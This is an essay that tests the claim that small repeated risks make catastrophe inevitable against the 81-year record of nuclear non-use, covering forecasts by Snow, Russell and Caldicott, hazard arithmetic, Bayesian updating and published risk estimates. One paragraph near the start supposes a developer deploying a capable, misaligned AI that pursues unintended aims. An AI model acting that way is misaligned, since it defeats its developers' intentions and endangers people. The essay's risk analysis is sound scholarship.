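# Eighty years without nuclear use as a test of the argument that repeated risk makes catastrophe inevitable

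## Predictions of nuclear war and the record since 1945

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and on Nagasaki on 9 August. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. By October 2026 this record had lasted 81 years, through the Cold War and several later wars in which at least one side had nuclear weapons. Nine states have them now: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, whose government neither confirms nor denies having them.

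From the 1950s to the 1980s, many scientists, philosophers and physicians told the public that nuclear war was almost certain unless governments changed course, and a few gave a deadline. Much of this forecasting rested on the argument that a risk repeated over many actors and many years makes catastrophe nearly certain, even if the risk in any single year is small. This can be called the cumulative-hazard argument.

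Non-use here means that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Threats and tests do not count as use, though states have carried out more than two thousand tests. The hazard is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. A near miss is a crisis, accident or false alarm that could have led to nuclear use but did not. Perkins (2014), in *Accidental Nuclear War and Russell's "Early Warning"*, recounts one from June 1980, when a defective 46-cent chip caused American warning computers to show a nonexistent Soviet missile attack.

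Some writers now make an argument of the same form about artificial intelligence. Several companies and states are building advanced AI, and any of them might one day deploy a system that is capable enough to cause a catastrophe and misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Because each developer adds to the risk and the risk recurs every year, these writers conclude that some developer will eventually deploy such a system, even if most are careful.

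### What the forecasters predicted

C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years in government service, made one of the best-known dated forecasts in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, his December 1960 address to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He argued that scientists understood the odds better than politicians did and had a duty to say so. Apart from the dated forecast, he made a general claim that if enough states make enough nuclear weapons, some will blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness". He gave no date for this and no number for "enough".

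His other claim was that if the arms race accelerated, other countries joined in and governments reached no agreement to stop nuclear tests, China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years at most, and within ten years at most "some of those bombs are going off". He called this a certainty and contrasted it with the "finite risk" of accepting limits on nuclear arms.

The ten years ended at the close of 1970 without a nuclear explosion outside a test. Snow had forecast disaster if nuclear weapons were not restricted, and that condition was only partly met, which partly excuses his forecast. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But they kept testing underground and building weapons, and China exploded its first bomb in 1964. Snow had described a test agreement as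 a mere token, a first step towards restricting the weapons themselves. That restriction did not follow in the 1960s, so the decade looked more like the case in which he had forecast disaster.

His prediction included bombs that go off by mistake, so an accident could have proved him right without ending the record of non-use. On 23 January 1961, four weeks after the address, an American B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs aboard. According to Perkins, two of the three safety mechanisms on one of the bombs failed. Five years later, after a mid-air collision over Palomares, Spain, the conventional explosives in two hydrogen bombs detonated and scattered plutonium over the area, but there was no nuclear explosion.

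Joseph Nye, an American political scientist who wrote on the ethics of nuclear weapons, attributes the phrase "mathematical certainty" to Snow, but it does not occur in the address. Snow spoke of "engineering truth" when he explained how fast a state could build a bomb, and of "statistical truth" when he said that some bombs would blow up. Nye's phrase does match Snow's tone, since Snow used the word "certainty" about his ten-year forecast. But Snow predicted that some bombs would explode, from whatever cause, and Nye's phrase can easily be misread as a prediction of nuclear war.

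Ten years earlier, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell had made a far larger prediction. His essay "The Future of Mankind", which UnHerd (2021) dates to 1950, opens by predicting that, barring something quite unforeseeable, one of three things would happen by the end of the century: human life would end, the survivors of a catastrophic fall in population would return to barbarism, or a single government would rule the world and hold all the major weapons of war. According to The Japan Times (2016), Russell saw world government as the only alternative to the other two.

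None of Russell's three outcomes had happened by the end of the century. UnHerd reproduces a post by Stefan Schubert, a researcher at Oxford, who called the prediction "quite wrong", then lists ten candidates for the unforeseeable event, some of them jokes. The serious ones include mutual deterrence, the collapse of Soviet communism and the 1983 decision by Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, to treat a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. Russell's exception for unforeseeable events makes his forecast hard to refute on a strict reading, because anyone can point to a cause that nobody saw coming. Deterrence doesn't fit that exception, however, because other people had described it in print four years before he wrote.

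Russell was right about how nuclear weapons would develop but wrong about what governments would do with them. *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey, 1984) records that he told the House of Lords in November 1945 that atomic weapons would become cheaper and more destructive, that a fusion bomb would follow, and that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb within a few years. All of these predictions came true. The Soviet Union had its bomb in 1949, although General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the American bomb project, had told people not to expect one before 1965.

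That mistake shaped Russell's policy advice. Between 1945 and 1948 he proposed that the West threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. In Lackey's reconstruction, Russell reasoned that an atomic war was likely at some point once both sides had the bomb, and that a short one-sided war now would be a lesser evil than a vast two-sided war later. Lackey reads the proposal as a more or less qualified call for preventive war, but Perkins rejects the charge that Russell urged the West to attack. On either reading, the belief that a later war was likely made an immediate threat of war look prudent. The United States was poorly prepared to carry out such a threat in any case, since it had no more than fifty atomic bombs in 1948 and its bomber crews were failing their exercises.

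In his later warnings Russell mostly stopped giving a date. In a comparison widely attributed to him, one may reasonably expect a man to stay on a tightrope for ten minutes but not for two hundred years. The time since 1945 is less than half of that longer period. The comparison also assumes that the walker never improves. In a passage from his 1959 book *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* that Lackey quotes at length, Russell compared the conduct of the two blocs to "Chicken", a game in which two drivers steer straight at each other and the first to swerve is disgraced. Statesmen might play it a few times without harm, he wrote, but "sooner or later" both sides would come to dread loss of face more than annihilation. The danger in this game grows from one round to the next because the players' fears change, whereas on the tightrope it is the same at every step.

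Russell's confidence also varied. In *Has Man a Future?* (1961), he says only that the human race "may soon be dying". In his last manuscript, which he marked "1967", he thought it practically certain that the next serious war would exterminate mankind. That claim is about the effects of such a war and doesn't predict whether or when one will happen.

Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician, had been president of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons. In *We the People*, a lecture at Oregon State University in October 1984, she said that the missiles the United States was then building "will make nuclear war a mathematical certainty" (Caldicott 1984). The phrase that Nye attributes to Snow therefore does appear in the literature, but a generation later and about a different danger.

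Caldicott based her argument on the Pershing II, a missile that the United States was placing in West Germany. It could reach Moscow in six minutes instead of thirty, which left no time to find out whether an alarm was false. She argued that Soviet leaders would therefore hand the decision to computers, which made mistakes. She put the errors in the American warning system at 240 a year and rising, and concluded that accidental war was "only a matter of time". She said war was almost inevitable unless the public rose up to stop it, and called the presidential election of November 1984 a referendum on the fate of the Earth, but she did not predict the year in which war would come. Science for Peace's *Danger Of Accidental Nuclear War* (1984), a memorandum that a Canadian group had handed to Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau in January, began with the same six-minute flight time and Soviet plan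 to launch on warning. It concluded that the missiles greatly increased the danger of accidental war, which 81 years of non-use cannot disprove.

Caldicott (1986) came closer to setting a deadline in *Stop the Nuclear Madness*, a talk to student nurses in Marquette, Michigan. She said that any war would lead to a nuclear war, and that if people did not give up war, "we'll know in our lifetime that we failed". She added that this would be soon.

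President Reagan, whose defeat she had hoped for, won the election of 1984. Three years later he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to abolish intermediate-range missiles, including the Pershing II, which ended the six-minute problem in Europe. A defender can fairly say that this removed the cause she feared most, but she had also named other weapons, including the Trident II submarine missile, which the American navy has carried since 1990. The wars in the Gulf in 1991, between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999, in Iraq from 2003 and in Ukraine since 2022 all count against the claim about any war.

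### Those who expected the bomb to prevent war

The opposite forecast, that fear of retaliation would prevent nuclear war, also dates from the first years of the bomb. This idea is called deterrence. The American strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to avert them. He reasoned that a government expecting retaliation in kind would gain nothing by striking first, so the most urgent task was to make sure that American forces could survive an attack and strike back. He did not promise that deterrence would work. Winston Churchill expressed a similar idea in the House of Commons in March 1955, when he said that safety might prove to be "the sturdy child of terror".

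Others thought the alarm was overdone. Perkins records that Edward Teller, the physicist most closely associated with the American hydrogen bomb, accused Russell in a televised debate in February 1960 of "very greatly exaggerating" the danger. *The Legacy of Hiroshima* (Teller and Brown, 1962) has a chapter titled "How to Be an Optimist in the Nuclear Age". In *The British Attitude to Deterrence*, Strachey (1961) found wide agreement in Britain on what a full-scale nuclear war would do, but no generally held view on whether deterrence worked.

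Lackey thinks the great weakness of Russell's 1959 book is that it doesn't analyze mutual deterrence, even though the first missile submarines, which would make retaliation hard to prevent, were already being built. The criticism is fair, but deterrence theory alone would not have answered the pessimists. Snow expected bombs to go off through accident or madness, Russell expected pride to overcome the fear of death, and Caldicott expected a computer error. In 1986 Caldicott dismissed Nye and his Harvard colleagues by name because they treated war and peace as a matter of rational policy. The two camps could agree that a calculating government will not start a nuclear war, but they disagreed about how often governments, officers and warning systems would miscalculate, and nobody in 1960 had much evidence about that.

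### Which predictions have failed

Writers often treat three claims as one: that somebody will use a nuclear weapon, that there will be a large nuclear war, and that it will happen by a certain date. The first can be true without the second, as it was in 1945. Sir John Cockcroft, a British physicist, linked the two by warning that small nations might use nuclear weapons against one another and set off a chain of retaliation. That chain "could" spread to all countries, according to the report of his remarks in The Press, *Nuclear War Warning* (1967). Caldicott did not similarly qualify the step from a faulty computer to the end of life on Earth.

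The predictions with dates have failed. Snow predicted that bombs would go off by 1970, and they did not. Russell predicted a catastrophe or a world government by the end of the century, and neither came. Caldicott's "soon" has also failed on any ordinary reading after forty years, although some of the students who heard her are still within the lifetime she spoke of. These forecasts implied a very high annual risk. If "certainty" means a 99 per cent chance and the risk is the same every year, Snow's ten-year forecast requires an annual risk of about 37 per cent, and a catastrophe within Russell's fifty years requires about 9 per cent.

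Snow's general "statistical truth", Russell's "sooner or later" and Caldicott's "matter of time" give no date, so no number of years without nuclear use can refute them. Perkins made the same kind of claim as recently as 2014, writing that even a few nations with a few hundred weapons each would run "a near-certain risk of eventual nuclear disaster". One explosion would bear out the weakest of these claims. Brodie's hope, by contrast, would end with a single war between nuclear powers, and no length of peace can completely fulfil it. The years since 1945 are evidence for or against an undated prediction only if someone assigns it a yearly probability.

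## How small yearly risks add up to near-certainty

Once someone has assigned a yearly probability, simple arithmetic turns it into a forecast for any stretch of years. Suppose the hazard is h in every year. The chance of getting through one year without the catastrophe is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is the product of T such chances, (1 − h)^T. Subtracting that from 1 gives the cumulative probability, which is the chance that the catastrophe happens at least once in those years:

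1 − (1 − h)^T

If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, a child with 85 years to live has about a 57 per cent chance of seeing the catastrophe. Adding up the yearly risks would give 85 per cent, which is too high because the risk in a later year matters only if the earlier years have passed safely.

The same reasoning applies to several actors, such as states, commanders or companies building AI. If N actors each have the hazard h and none of them affects the others, the exponent becomes N times T. Ten actors at 0.1 per cent each produce a cumulative probability of about 57 per cent over 85 years, almost the same as one actor at 1 per cent. Each of the ten alone would have only an 8 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe in that time.

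| Yearly hazard | Chance within 85 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% | Years until it reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 92% | 23 | 150 |
| 1% | 57% | 69 | 460 |
| One third of 1% | 25% | 210 | 1,400 |
| 0.1% | 8% | 690 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 100 million | less than 0.0001% | 69 million | 460 million |

Every constant hazard in the table eventually leads to near-certainty, but the waiting time ranges from a few generations to hundreds of millions of years. For this reason, Martin Hellman refuses in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* to speak of "the probability of a nuclear war" without specifying a time period. Hellman, a Stanford electrical engineer who co-invented public-key cryptography, has worked on nuclear risk since the 1980s.

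Forecasters do not always calculate how a yearly risk adds up. According to Slashdot's *Nobel Prize-Winning Physicist Predicts Humankind Won't Survive Another 50 Years*, the physicist David Gross put the risk of nuclear war at 2 per cent a year and called a person's chances of living another 50 years "very small". At a constant 2 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 50 years is about 36 per cent.

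### The premises

A small yearly risk of nuclear use adds up to near-certainty under four assumptions: the risk stays above some fixed positive level, later years resemble earlier ones, the actors are independent, and nobody ends the risk, for instance by abolishing the weapons for good.

Some of these assumptions can be dropped without weakening the argument much. The risk can vary from year to year, as long as it never falls below some minimum above zero. If that minimum is 0.1 per cent, the cumulative probability rises at least as fast as in the 0.1 per cent row of the table.

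Whether the actors' risks are independent affects how soon catastrophe should come more than whether it eventually does. Risks are correlated when one actor's failure or restraint makes another's more likely, so multiplying the separate chances gives the wrong answer. If the ten actors at 0.1 per cent always failed together, the hazard for the whole group would be 0.1 per cent a year, and the chance over 85 years would be 8 per cent instead of 57. The floor would be lower but still above zero. Ending the exposure would remove the floor by reducing the hazard to zero. Inevitability therefore depends on the floor, and the other assumptions mostly determine how soon the catastrophe should come.

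### When the total stays below certainty

If the yearly hazard falls fast enough, there is a lasting chance that the catastrophe never happens. If the hazards in successive years are h₁, h₂, h₃, …, the chance of escaping all of them is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)… For a small hazard, 1 − h is very close to e^(−h), where e is the constant 2.718…, so the product is about e^(−S), where S is the sum of the hazards. If S is finite, the chance of escape stays above zero however many years pass. Suppose the hazard starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, never reaching zero. The hazards add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 per cent, so the chance that the catastrophe ever happens is about 2 per cent.

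In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) calculated that if the yearly risk of war shrinks by the same proportion every year, the probability that war ever occurs stays below 1, whatever the starting risk. That probability goes to 1 if the yearly risk never falls. It also goes to 1 if the reductions themselves shrink at a constant rate, because the yearly risk then levels off above zero. For example, if governments cut the risk by a half in one year, a quarter in the next, an eighth in the year after and so on, it settles at about 29 per cent of its starting level, which delays war but still makes it certain eventually.

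A catastrophe can also be mathematically certain but too remote to matter in practice. If the hazard is 1 per cent in the first year, 1/2 per cent in the second, 1/3 per cent in the third, and so on, the yearly hazards have no finite sum, so catastrophe is certain eventually. But the cumulative chance would take roughly 10^30 years to reach 50 per cent.

### The case for inevitability

Hellman's 1980s essay *Nuclear War* compares the repeated risk of nuclear war to Russian roulette. A player who loads one of six chambers and keeps spinning the cylinder and pulling the trigger will eventually die. With 600 chambers, he can expect to live a hundred times as long. If he plays once a day, he has about a 5 per cent chance of dying in the first month and may last for years, but his death is "merely delayed". Hellman counted every small war, military alert and computer error as a pull of the trigger.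 Each carries a small risk, he wrote, but over a century they make nuclear war "virtually inevitable".

He concluded that halving the world's 50,000 nuclear weapons would not change the outcome. Eliminating them would not change it either, since people would still know how to build new ones and would be under great pressure to do so in a war. He thought the only way to survive was to put down the gun, by which he meant giving up the mentality of war.

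Hellman is right that a single improvement only delays catastrophe, but his analogy fixes the number of chambers in the revolver. If that number started at 600 and doubled after every pull, the player's chance of ever being shot would be about a third of 1 per cent. The analogy cannot show whether nuclear risk can fall nearly that fast, because that depends on governments and weapons.

His later work leaves more room for gradual progress. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) still holds that on the current path nuclear war is a matter of when, not if. But he also describes steps towards what he calls a state of acceptable risk, including a reduction to 1,000 warheads worldwide. Elsewhere he gives one in 100 million a year as an example of an acceptable level, which is about the risk of an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction. By the logic of the revolver,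 a constant yearly risk of that size also makes catastrophe inevitable, but he accepts it because the wait is so long. His practical argument is that catastrophe will come too soon, and that depends on the size of the yearly risk.

In *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (2022), Matthew Rendall, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, defends the argument against the objection that nuclear risk differs from a game of chance because people control it. He compares nuclear war to murder. People choose to commit murder, yet in a city with ten murders a year everyone can be confident that there will be another within the decade, unless something changes drastically. Pandemics are also partly under human control, and nobody expects to avoid them for ever. Rendall accepts that skill has helped to prevent nuclear war, just as it keeps aircraft in the air, but he thinks luck has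 also played a part and that "good luck eventually runs out".

This shows that human control does not by itself make a risk go away. But much of the murder comparison's force comes from the high number of murders. Even if the city's murder rate halved every year, about twenty more people would be killed, so at least one further murder would be almost certain. If a 1 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war fell equally fast, the total probability of war would be only 2 per cent. Rendall also writes that any event with a non-zero probability is all but inevitable given long enough. He cites Avenhaus and colleagues in support, although their main result describes an exception. Rendall allows for exceptions too, saying that if the yearly probability is low enough, people may solve the problem before war breaks out, or something else may destroy them first.

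### Coin flips and loaded dice

Advocates of abolishing nuclear weapons sometimes compare the risk to flipping a coin. The chance of heads is 50 per cent on one flip, but the chance of at least one head in ten flips is 99.9 per cent. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, replies that the comparison misleads because coin flips are independent, whereas human interactions are more like loaded dice, where one throw can change the odds of the next. He argues that the high risk of war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union clashed over Soviet missiles in Cuba, made war less likely in 1963 because leaders on both sides had learned from the crisis or been terrified by it.

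Nye makes the argument he is attacking look stronger than it is. He states that a 1 per cent chance of war in forty years becomes 99 per cent after 8,000 years. Compounding the risk gives about 87 per cent, and reaching 99 per cent would take more than 18,000 years. He also repeats the abolitionists' point that halving the risk every year would never bring it to zero, without adding that the total risk would then stay low however many years passed.

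Nye's main objection refutes the assumption of a constant hazard but not the general argument. By definition, the hazard for 1963 assumes that 1962 passed safely, so it already reflects whatever leaders learned in the crisis. Multiplying the yearly chances of escape is therefore correct even when one year influences the next, and catastrophe will still happen eventually unless the yearly risk keeps falling. To refute inevitability, Nye would have to show that leaders go on learning and that the lessons last. He claims only that the right choices can "in principle" bring the probability close to zero.

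Events in one year can also raise the risk in later years, as in Russell's comparison with the game of Chicken, where fear of losing face grows with every round. And the crises that teach leaders caution may themselves be very dangerous. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the missile crisis between one in three and even. At one in three, the crisis alone carried as much risk as forty years at 1 per cent a year. If leaders learn only from crises like that, a catastrophe is likely before they have learned enough to reduce the risk. But Hellman notes that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the risk at one in a hundred. On that estimate, the crisis carried no more risk than a single year at 1 per cent.

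Nye concedes that purely accidental war might fit the coin-flip model, though he thinks such wars are rare and might stay limited. The concession matters more than he allows, because if the risk of accidental war stays the same, the total risk can't fall below it, even as the risk of deliberate war falls towards zero.

### How far ahead anyone can project

James Scouras, a researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, grants in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (2019) that even a very low yearly likelihood of nuclear war makes it nearly certain over enough years if that likelihood never decreases. But in *Reflections*, a chapter in the same volume as Hellman's on risk assessment, he calls projections of a decade or more "inherently suspect" because the world changes too fast to justify confidence in them. He considers it improbable that the risk will never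 decline, and says that calculations based on that assumption need reconsidering.

The argument does not need the strong assumption that the hazard never declines. It still holds if the risk falls for decades and then settles at a positive level. Scouras gives no reason to think that the risk will keep falling, and in the same chapter he describes new dangers from North Korea, Russia and China after a period in which concern about nuclear war had plummeted. If the world is changing too fast for anyone to project a constant risk, no one can count on a declining risk either.

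The objection does more to weaken the numerical estimates. A yearly risk of 1 per cent adds up to slightly under 10 per cent over a decade, and if Scouras is right, a careful forecaster should not project beyond that. The figure of 57 per cent for a child's lifetime would then apply only if the yearly risk stayed at 1 per cent throughout.

In *An existential discussion*, Hellman and Cerf (2021) debate whether numbers help at all. Hellman grants that major events would change the risk over a million years, but he considers it reasonable to extend a yearly estimate over several decades because the estimate is already very uncertain. He doesn't believe the risk is really constant. In his chapter on risk assessment, he estimates that the worst month of the missile crisis probably carried more than 10 per cent of all the risk in 66 years of deterrence. He uses a constant rate because nobody knows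 when the next such month will come. That is a fair way to treat unpredictable crises, but only if they remain about as frequent and dangerous as before.

In March 2021 Hellman put the hazard at around 1 per cent a year. By October 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, he had raised it to about 1 per cent a month for as long as the war lasted. The revision supports Scouras's view that such estimates quickly go out of date, but it was upward, and one year at the new rate adds as much risk as twelve years at the old one.

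## What the years without use say about the yearly risk

Any estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear use implies a probability that there would have been none since Nagasaki. If the risk was the same h in each of the 81 years since then, that probability is (1 − h)^81. This is about 0.02 per cent if the yearly risk is 10 per cent, 8 per cent if it is 3 per cent, 44 per cent if it is 1 per cent, and 92 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent.

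One way to set an upper limit on the yearly hazard, h, is to find the value that would have made 81 years without nuclear use only 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − h)^81 = 0.05 gives h = 1 − 0.05^(1/81), or about 3.6 per cent, which statisticians call a 95 per cent upper bound. If the hazard were any higher, the chance of 81 years without use would have been less than 5 per cent. The bound does not rule out any hazard below 3.6 per cent, and it does not mean that the hazard has a 95 per cent chance of being lower than that.

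Under a rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that has happened in s of n trials has a chance of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of happening in the next. If each year counts as a trial, 81 years without nuclear use give a risk of 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent, for the next year. The rule assumes that, before the first trial, every yearly risk from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely, which implies an even chance of nuclear use in the first year. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on risks near 0 and near 100 per cent, and gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6 per cent. The first estimate is about twice the second only because the starting assumptions differ.

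Bayes's theorem shows how the record should change a belief about the hazard. Suppose someone in 1945 thought the hazard was 10, 3, 1 or 0.1 per cent, with all four equally likely. To update, they multiply the probability they gave each hazard by the chance of 81 safe years at that hazard, then rescale the results to add up to 100 per cent.

| Yearly hazard | Belief in 1945 | Chance of 81 years without use | Belief in 2026 |
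|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 3% | 25% | 8% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 25% | 44% | 30.5% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 92% | 63.6% |

The average of the four hazards, weighted by belief, falls from 3.5 per cent to about 0.55 per cent. Almost all of the fall comes from the two highest hazards. Eighty years without use were over 2,000 times more likely at a yearly hazard of 1 per cent than at 10 per cent. That difference is enough to overturn nearly any earlier belief in a hazard near 10 per cent, including the 9 per cent that Russell's forecast implied.

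Eighty years without nuclear use were only about twice as likely if the yearly risk was 0.1 per cent as if it was 1 per cent. Someone who began 90 per cent sure that the risk was 1 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent should still be 81 per cent sure. The evidence would favour the lower figure by twenty to one only after about 330 years without use. The difference between the two figures matters to the cumulative-risk argument because catastrophe takes about ten times as long to become likely at 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent. These calculations treat the record as ordinary evidence, which some philosophers dispute because a large enough war would have left nobody to observe it.

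### When the count starts and what it counts

Until August 1949 only the United States had the bomb, so it had no nuclear retaliation to fear. Starting the count in 1949 leaves 77 years and raises the upper bound only to 3.8 per cent and Laplace's estimate to 1.3 per cent. Hellman dates the era of nuclear deterrence from 1955, which leaves 71 years and a bound of 4.1 per cent. Including 1945 has a larger effect. With one year of use in 82, Laplace's rule gives 2.4 per cent, twice the estimate that starts just after Nagasaki. Leaving 1945 out is reasonable for anyone who thinks retaliation changed the risk, but it removes the only year of use from the data.

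Nobody has fought a large nuclear war in those 81 years either, so the upper bound for large wars is also 3.6 per cent a year, and Laplace's estimate is again 1.2 per cent. But the two yearly risks are equal only if every use grows into a large war. If one use in four did so, a 3.6 per cent limit on the risk of any use would imply a 0.9 per cent limit for large wars. We can't estimate the real fraction from the record, because no state has used a nuclear weapon against an opponent that could retaliate with one.

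The yearly risk has surely varied, and the 81 years without nuclear use limit only the sum of the risks over that period. By the approximation in the previous section, a run of safe years has a 5 per cent chance when the yearly risks add up to about 3, however they are spread across the years. A long safe record is therefore weak evidence about the present risk. If the yearly risk had jumped to 5 per cent in October 2022, the next four years would still have had an 81 per cent chance of passing safely.

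### Estimates built from partial failures

Because the years without nuclear use provide so little information about the yearly risk, analysts also study events that brought countries closer to war. Hellman illustrates the method with Concorde, which had no fatal crash until July 2000. Before then, its tyres had failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of those on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a fuel tank. In the crash, a burst tyre ruptured a tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. An analyst could have recognised the danger before the crash by estimating the chance of each step.

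Hellman's 2008 estimate for nuclear war used such a chain. He estimated how often events occur that could start a major crisis, how often such an event grows into one, and how often a major crisis leads to nuclear use. He put the last of these at 1 to 50 per cent. Combined with his best estimate of one major crisis in fifty years, that gives a yearly chance of use between 0.02 and 1 per cent.

Hellman now prefers a simpler argument, which he set out in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (2020), written for a study by the American National Academies. He rejects a risk of 10 per cent a year because the chance of surviving sixty years would then be less than one in 500. He rejects 0.1 per cent because it would mean that current policies could continue for about a thousand years before a full-scale nuclear war. That leaves 1 per cent as the nearest power of ten,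 which he takes to cover roughly 0.3 to 3 per cent. He says the vast majority of the about 1,000 people he has informally polled agreed with both limits.

Only Hellman's upper limit comes from the record of non-use. He supports the lower limit, 0.1 per cent a year, by reasoning that one crisis like that of 1962 in 66 years means about fifteen in a thousand years, and that at least one of the fifteen would probably end in nuclear war. If such crises were the only route to war, the yearly risk would exceed 0.1 per cent only if each crisis carried more than about a one-in-fifteen chance of war. Kennedy's reported odds for the missile crisis are well above that, but Bundy's one in a hundred is well below it and would imply a yearly risk of about 0.015 per cent. Hellman's lower limit therefore depends on whose estimate is closer to the truth, which the peaceful end of the crisis could not settle.

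Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, modelled one route to war, in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch missiles in reply. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that produce a failure. Their data on alarms came from American records for 1977 to 1983, when between 43 and 255 warnings a year led officers to hold a first conference and either none or two a year reached a second level of alarm. They put the yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis between 0 and 6 per cent, with 2 per cent most likely, and assumed that a crisis would last 13 to 30 days. They then ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing a value for every input from its range.

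The median result was a 0.9 per cent chance of such a war each year. The mean was 2 per cent, and 90 per cent of the results lay between 0.02 and 7 per cent. Assuming that leaders would never launch on a false alarm outside a crisis lowered the median to 0.3 per cent. A comparison of the model with the record assumed that the warning systems and procedures had been in place since about 1975. The 37 years without a war gave an upper bound of 8 per cent on the yearly risk, which is above all of these figures, so the test could not have rejected any of them.

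The model is weakest at its last step. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one false alarm that had led a national leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. A Norwegian research rocket set it off in 1995, and the leader did not launch. For steps that had never failed, they started from the same assumption as Laplace, whose rule puts the chance of failure at the next trial at one in three after one trial with no failures. The model therefore has the same problem of inference from zero events, with far fewer trials to learn from. Assuming fewer false alarms also lowers the estimated risk less than proportionally, because it leaves fewer alarms that officers are known to have stopped in time. Barrett and colleagues advise giving less weight to specific values than to ranges and trends.

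### A wider model and an average

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated the chance of nuclear war during the Cold War by considering three routes to it. For crises, he took the midpoint between Kennedy's and Bundy's odds, which gave a 21 per cent chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war. He assumed that all other Cold War crises together were as dangerous as a second missile crisis. Because none of these crises had led to a nuclear war or a major military provocation, he lowered the risk to 7.5 per cent for the missile crisis and 7.5 per cent for the others combined, or 14 per cent in total.

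The next route to nuclear war was an accident or false alarm. Lundgren weighted each known or likely mishap, for a total of 100 units, and counted one real mistake among them, the Soviet alarm of September 1983. Petrov reported that alarm as false without any technical reason, so Lundgren classed it as a failure of the Soviet command system that his report happened to correct. On that reading, the chance of a mishap causing nuclear war during the Cold War was 35 per cent. Without the Petrov incident, it would be 15 per cent.

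His last route to nuclear war was a conventional war between great powers. He used the wars of 1855 to 1945 to estimate that, without nuclear weapons, such a war would begin in 2.5 per cent of peaceful years. He then raised his estimate of how well nuclear threats deter war because of the long peace since 1945. He assumed that a general war would have a 65 per cent chance of becoming nuclear. This route added a 19 per cent chance of nuclear war.

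Together the three routes gave a 61 per cent chance of nuclear war during the Cold War, or 2.1 per cent a year. This estimate allows for the possibility of more crises and mishaps than there were, or of a crisis late in the Cold War, when both sides were under more pressure to launch on warning. When Lundgren counted only the crises and mishaps that did occur, he got 44 per cent, or 1.3 per cent a year. He also tested the 61 per cent estimate by halving or doubling ten main assumptions, either all to lower the risk or all to raise it. This gave a range of 16 to 95 per cent, or 0.4 to 6.5 per cent a year over 44 years.

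Lundgren says his odds for crises and mishaps fully account for the absence of nuclear war. That is true of the quantities he updates, but other inputs are untested assumptions. For example, he assumes a 50 per cent chance that a major provocation in a crisis would lead to nuclear war, which is untested because no such provocation has occurred.

Luisa Rodriguez combined several kinds of evidence in an analysis for Rethink Priorities (2019), a research organisation. She put the yearly chance of any nuclear war at 1.1 per cent and of a US–Russian nuclear war at 0.38 per cent, and warned that both figures are "deceptively precise". The lower one matches the plain average of three very different numbers:

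- 0.9 per cent, the median from Barrett and colleagues
- 0.24 per cent, from a 2015 survey of 50 national security experts
- 0.01 per cent, from superforecasters, people with unusually good results in forecasting tournaments, who were looking only as far as the start of 2021

Without the figure from Barrett and colleagues, the average would be about 0.13 per cent. Her figure for any nuclear war is based partly on the bombings of 1945, which she counts as one use in 74 years. It also uses a 2005 survey in which the median expert put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20 per cent, though none occurred in that time.

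### Surveys of experts and forecasters

For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent among experts and 1 per cent among superforecasters, which at a constant rate is about 0.25 and 0.05 per cent a year. Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers, called it the largest systematic survey of subject experts on nuclear risk, in an email that appears in Marginal Revolution's *New report on nuclear risk* (2024).

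The experts' figure is five times the superforecasters', but 81 years without such a catastrophe is only weak evidence for choosing between them, since the chance of that happening is 82 per cent at the experts' rate and 96 per cent at the superforecasters'. A later article on the survey, presented at Harvard's Belfer Center, repeats the experts' 5 per cent, so it is not a separate estimate. *Nuclear weapons*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 20 to 50 per cent.

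| Source | Event | Yearly chance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war | 1% | 0.3–3% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch on a false alarm | 0.9% (median) | 0.02–7% |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war during the Cold War | 2.1% | 0.4–6.5% |
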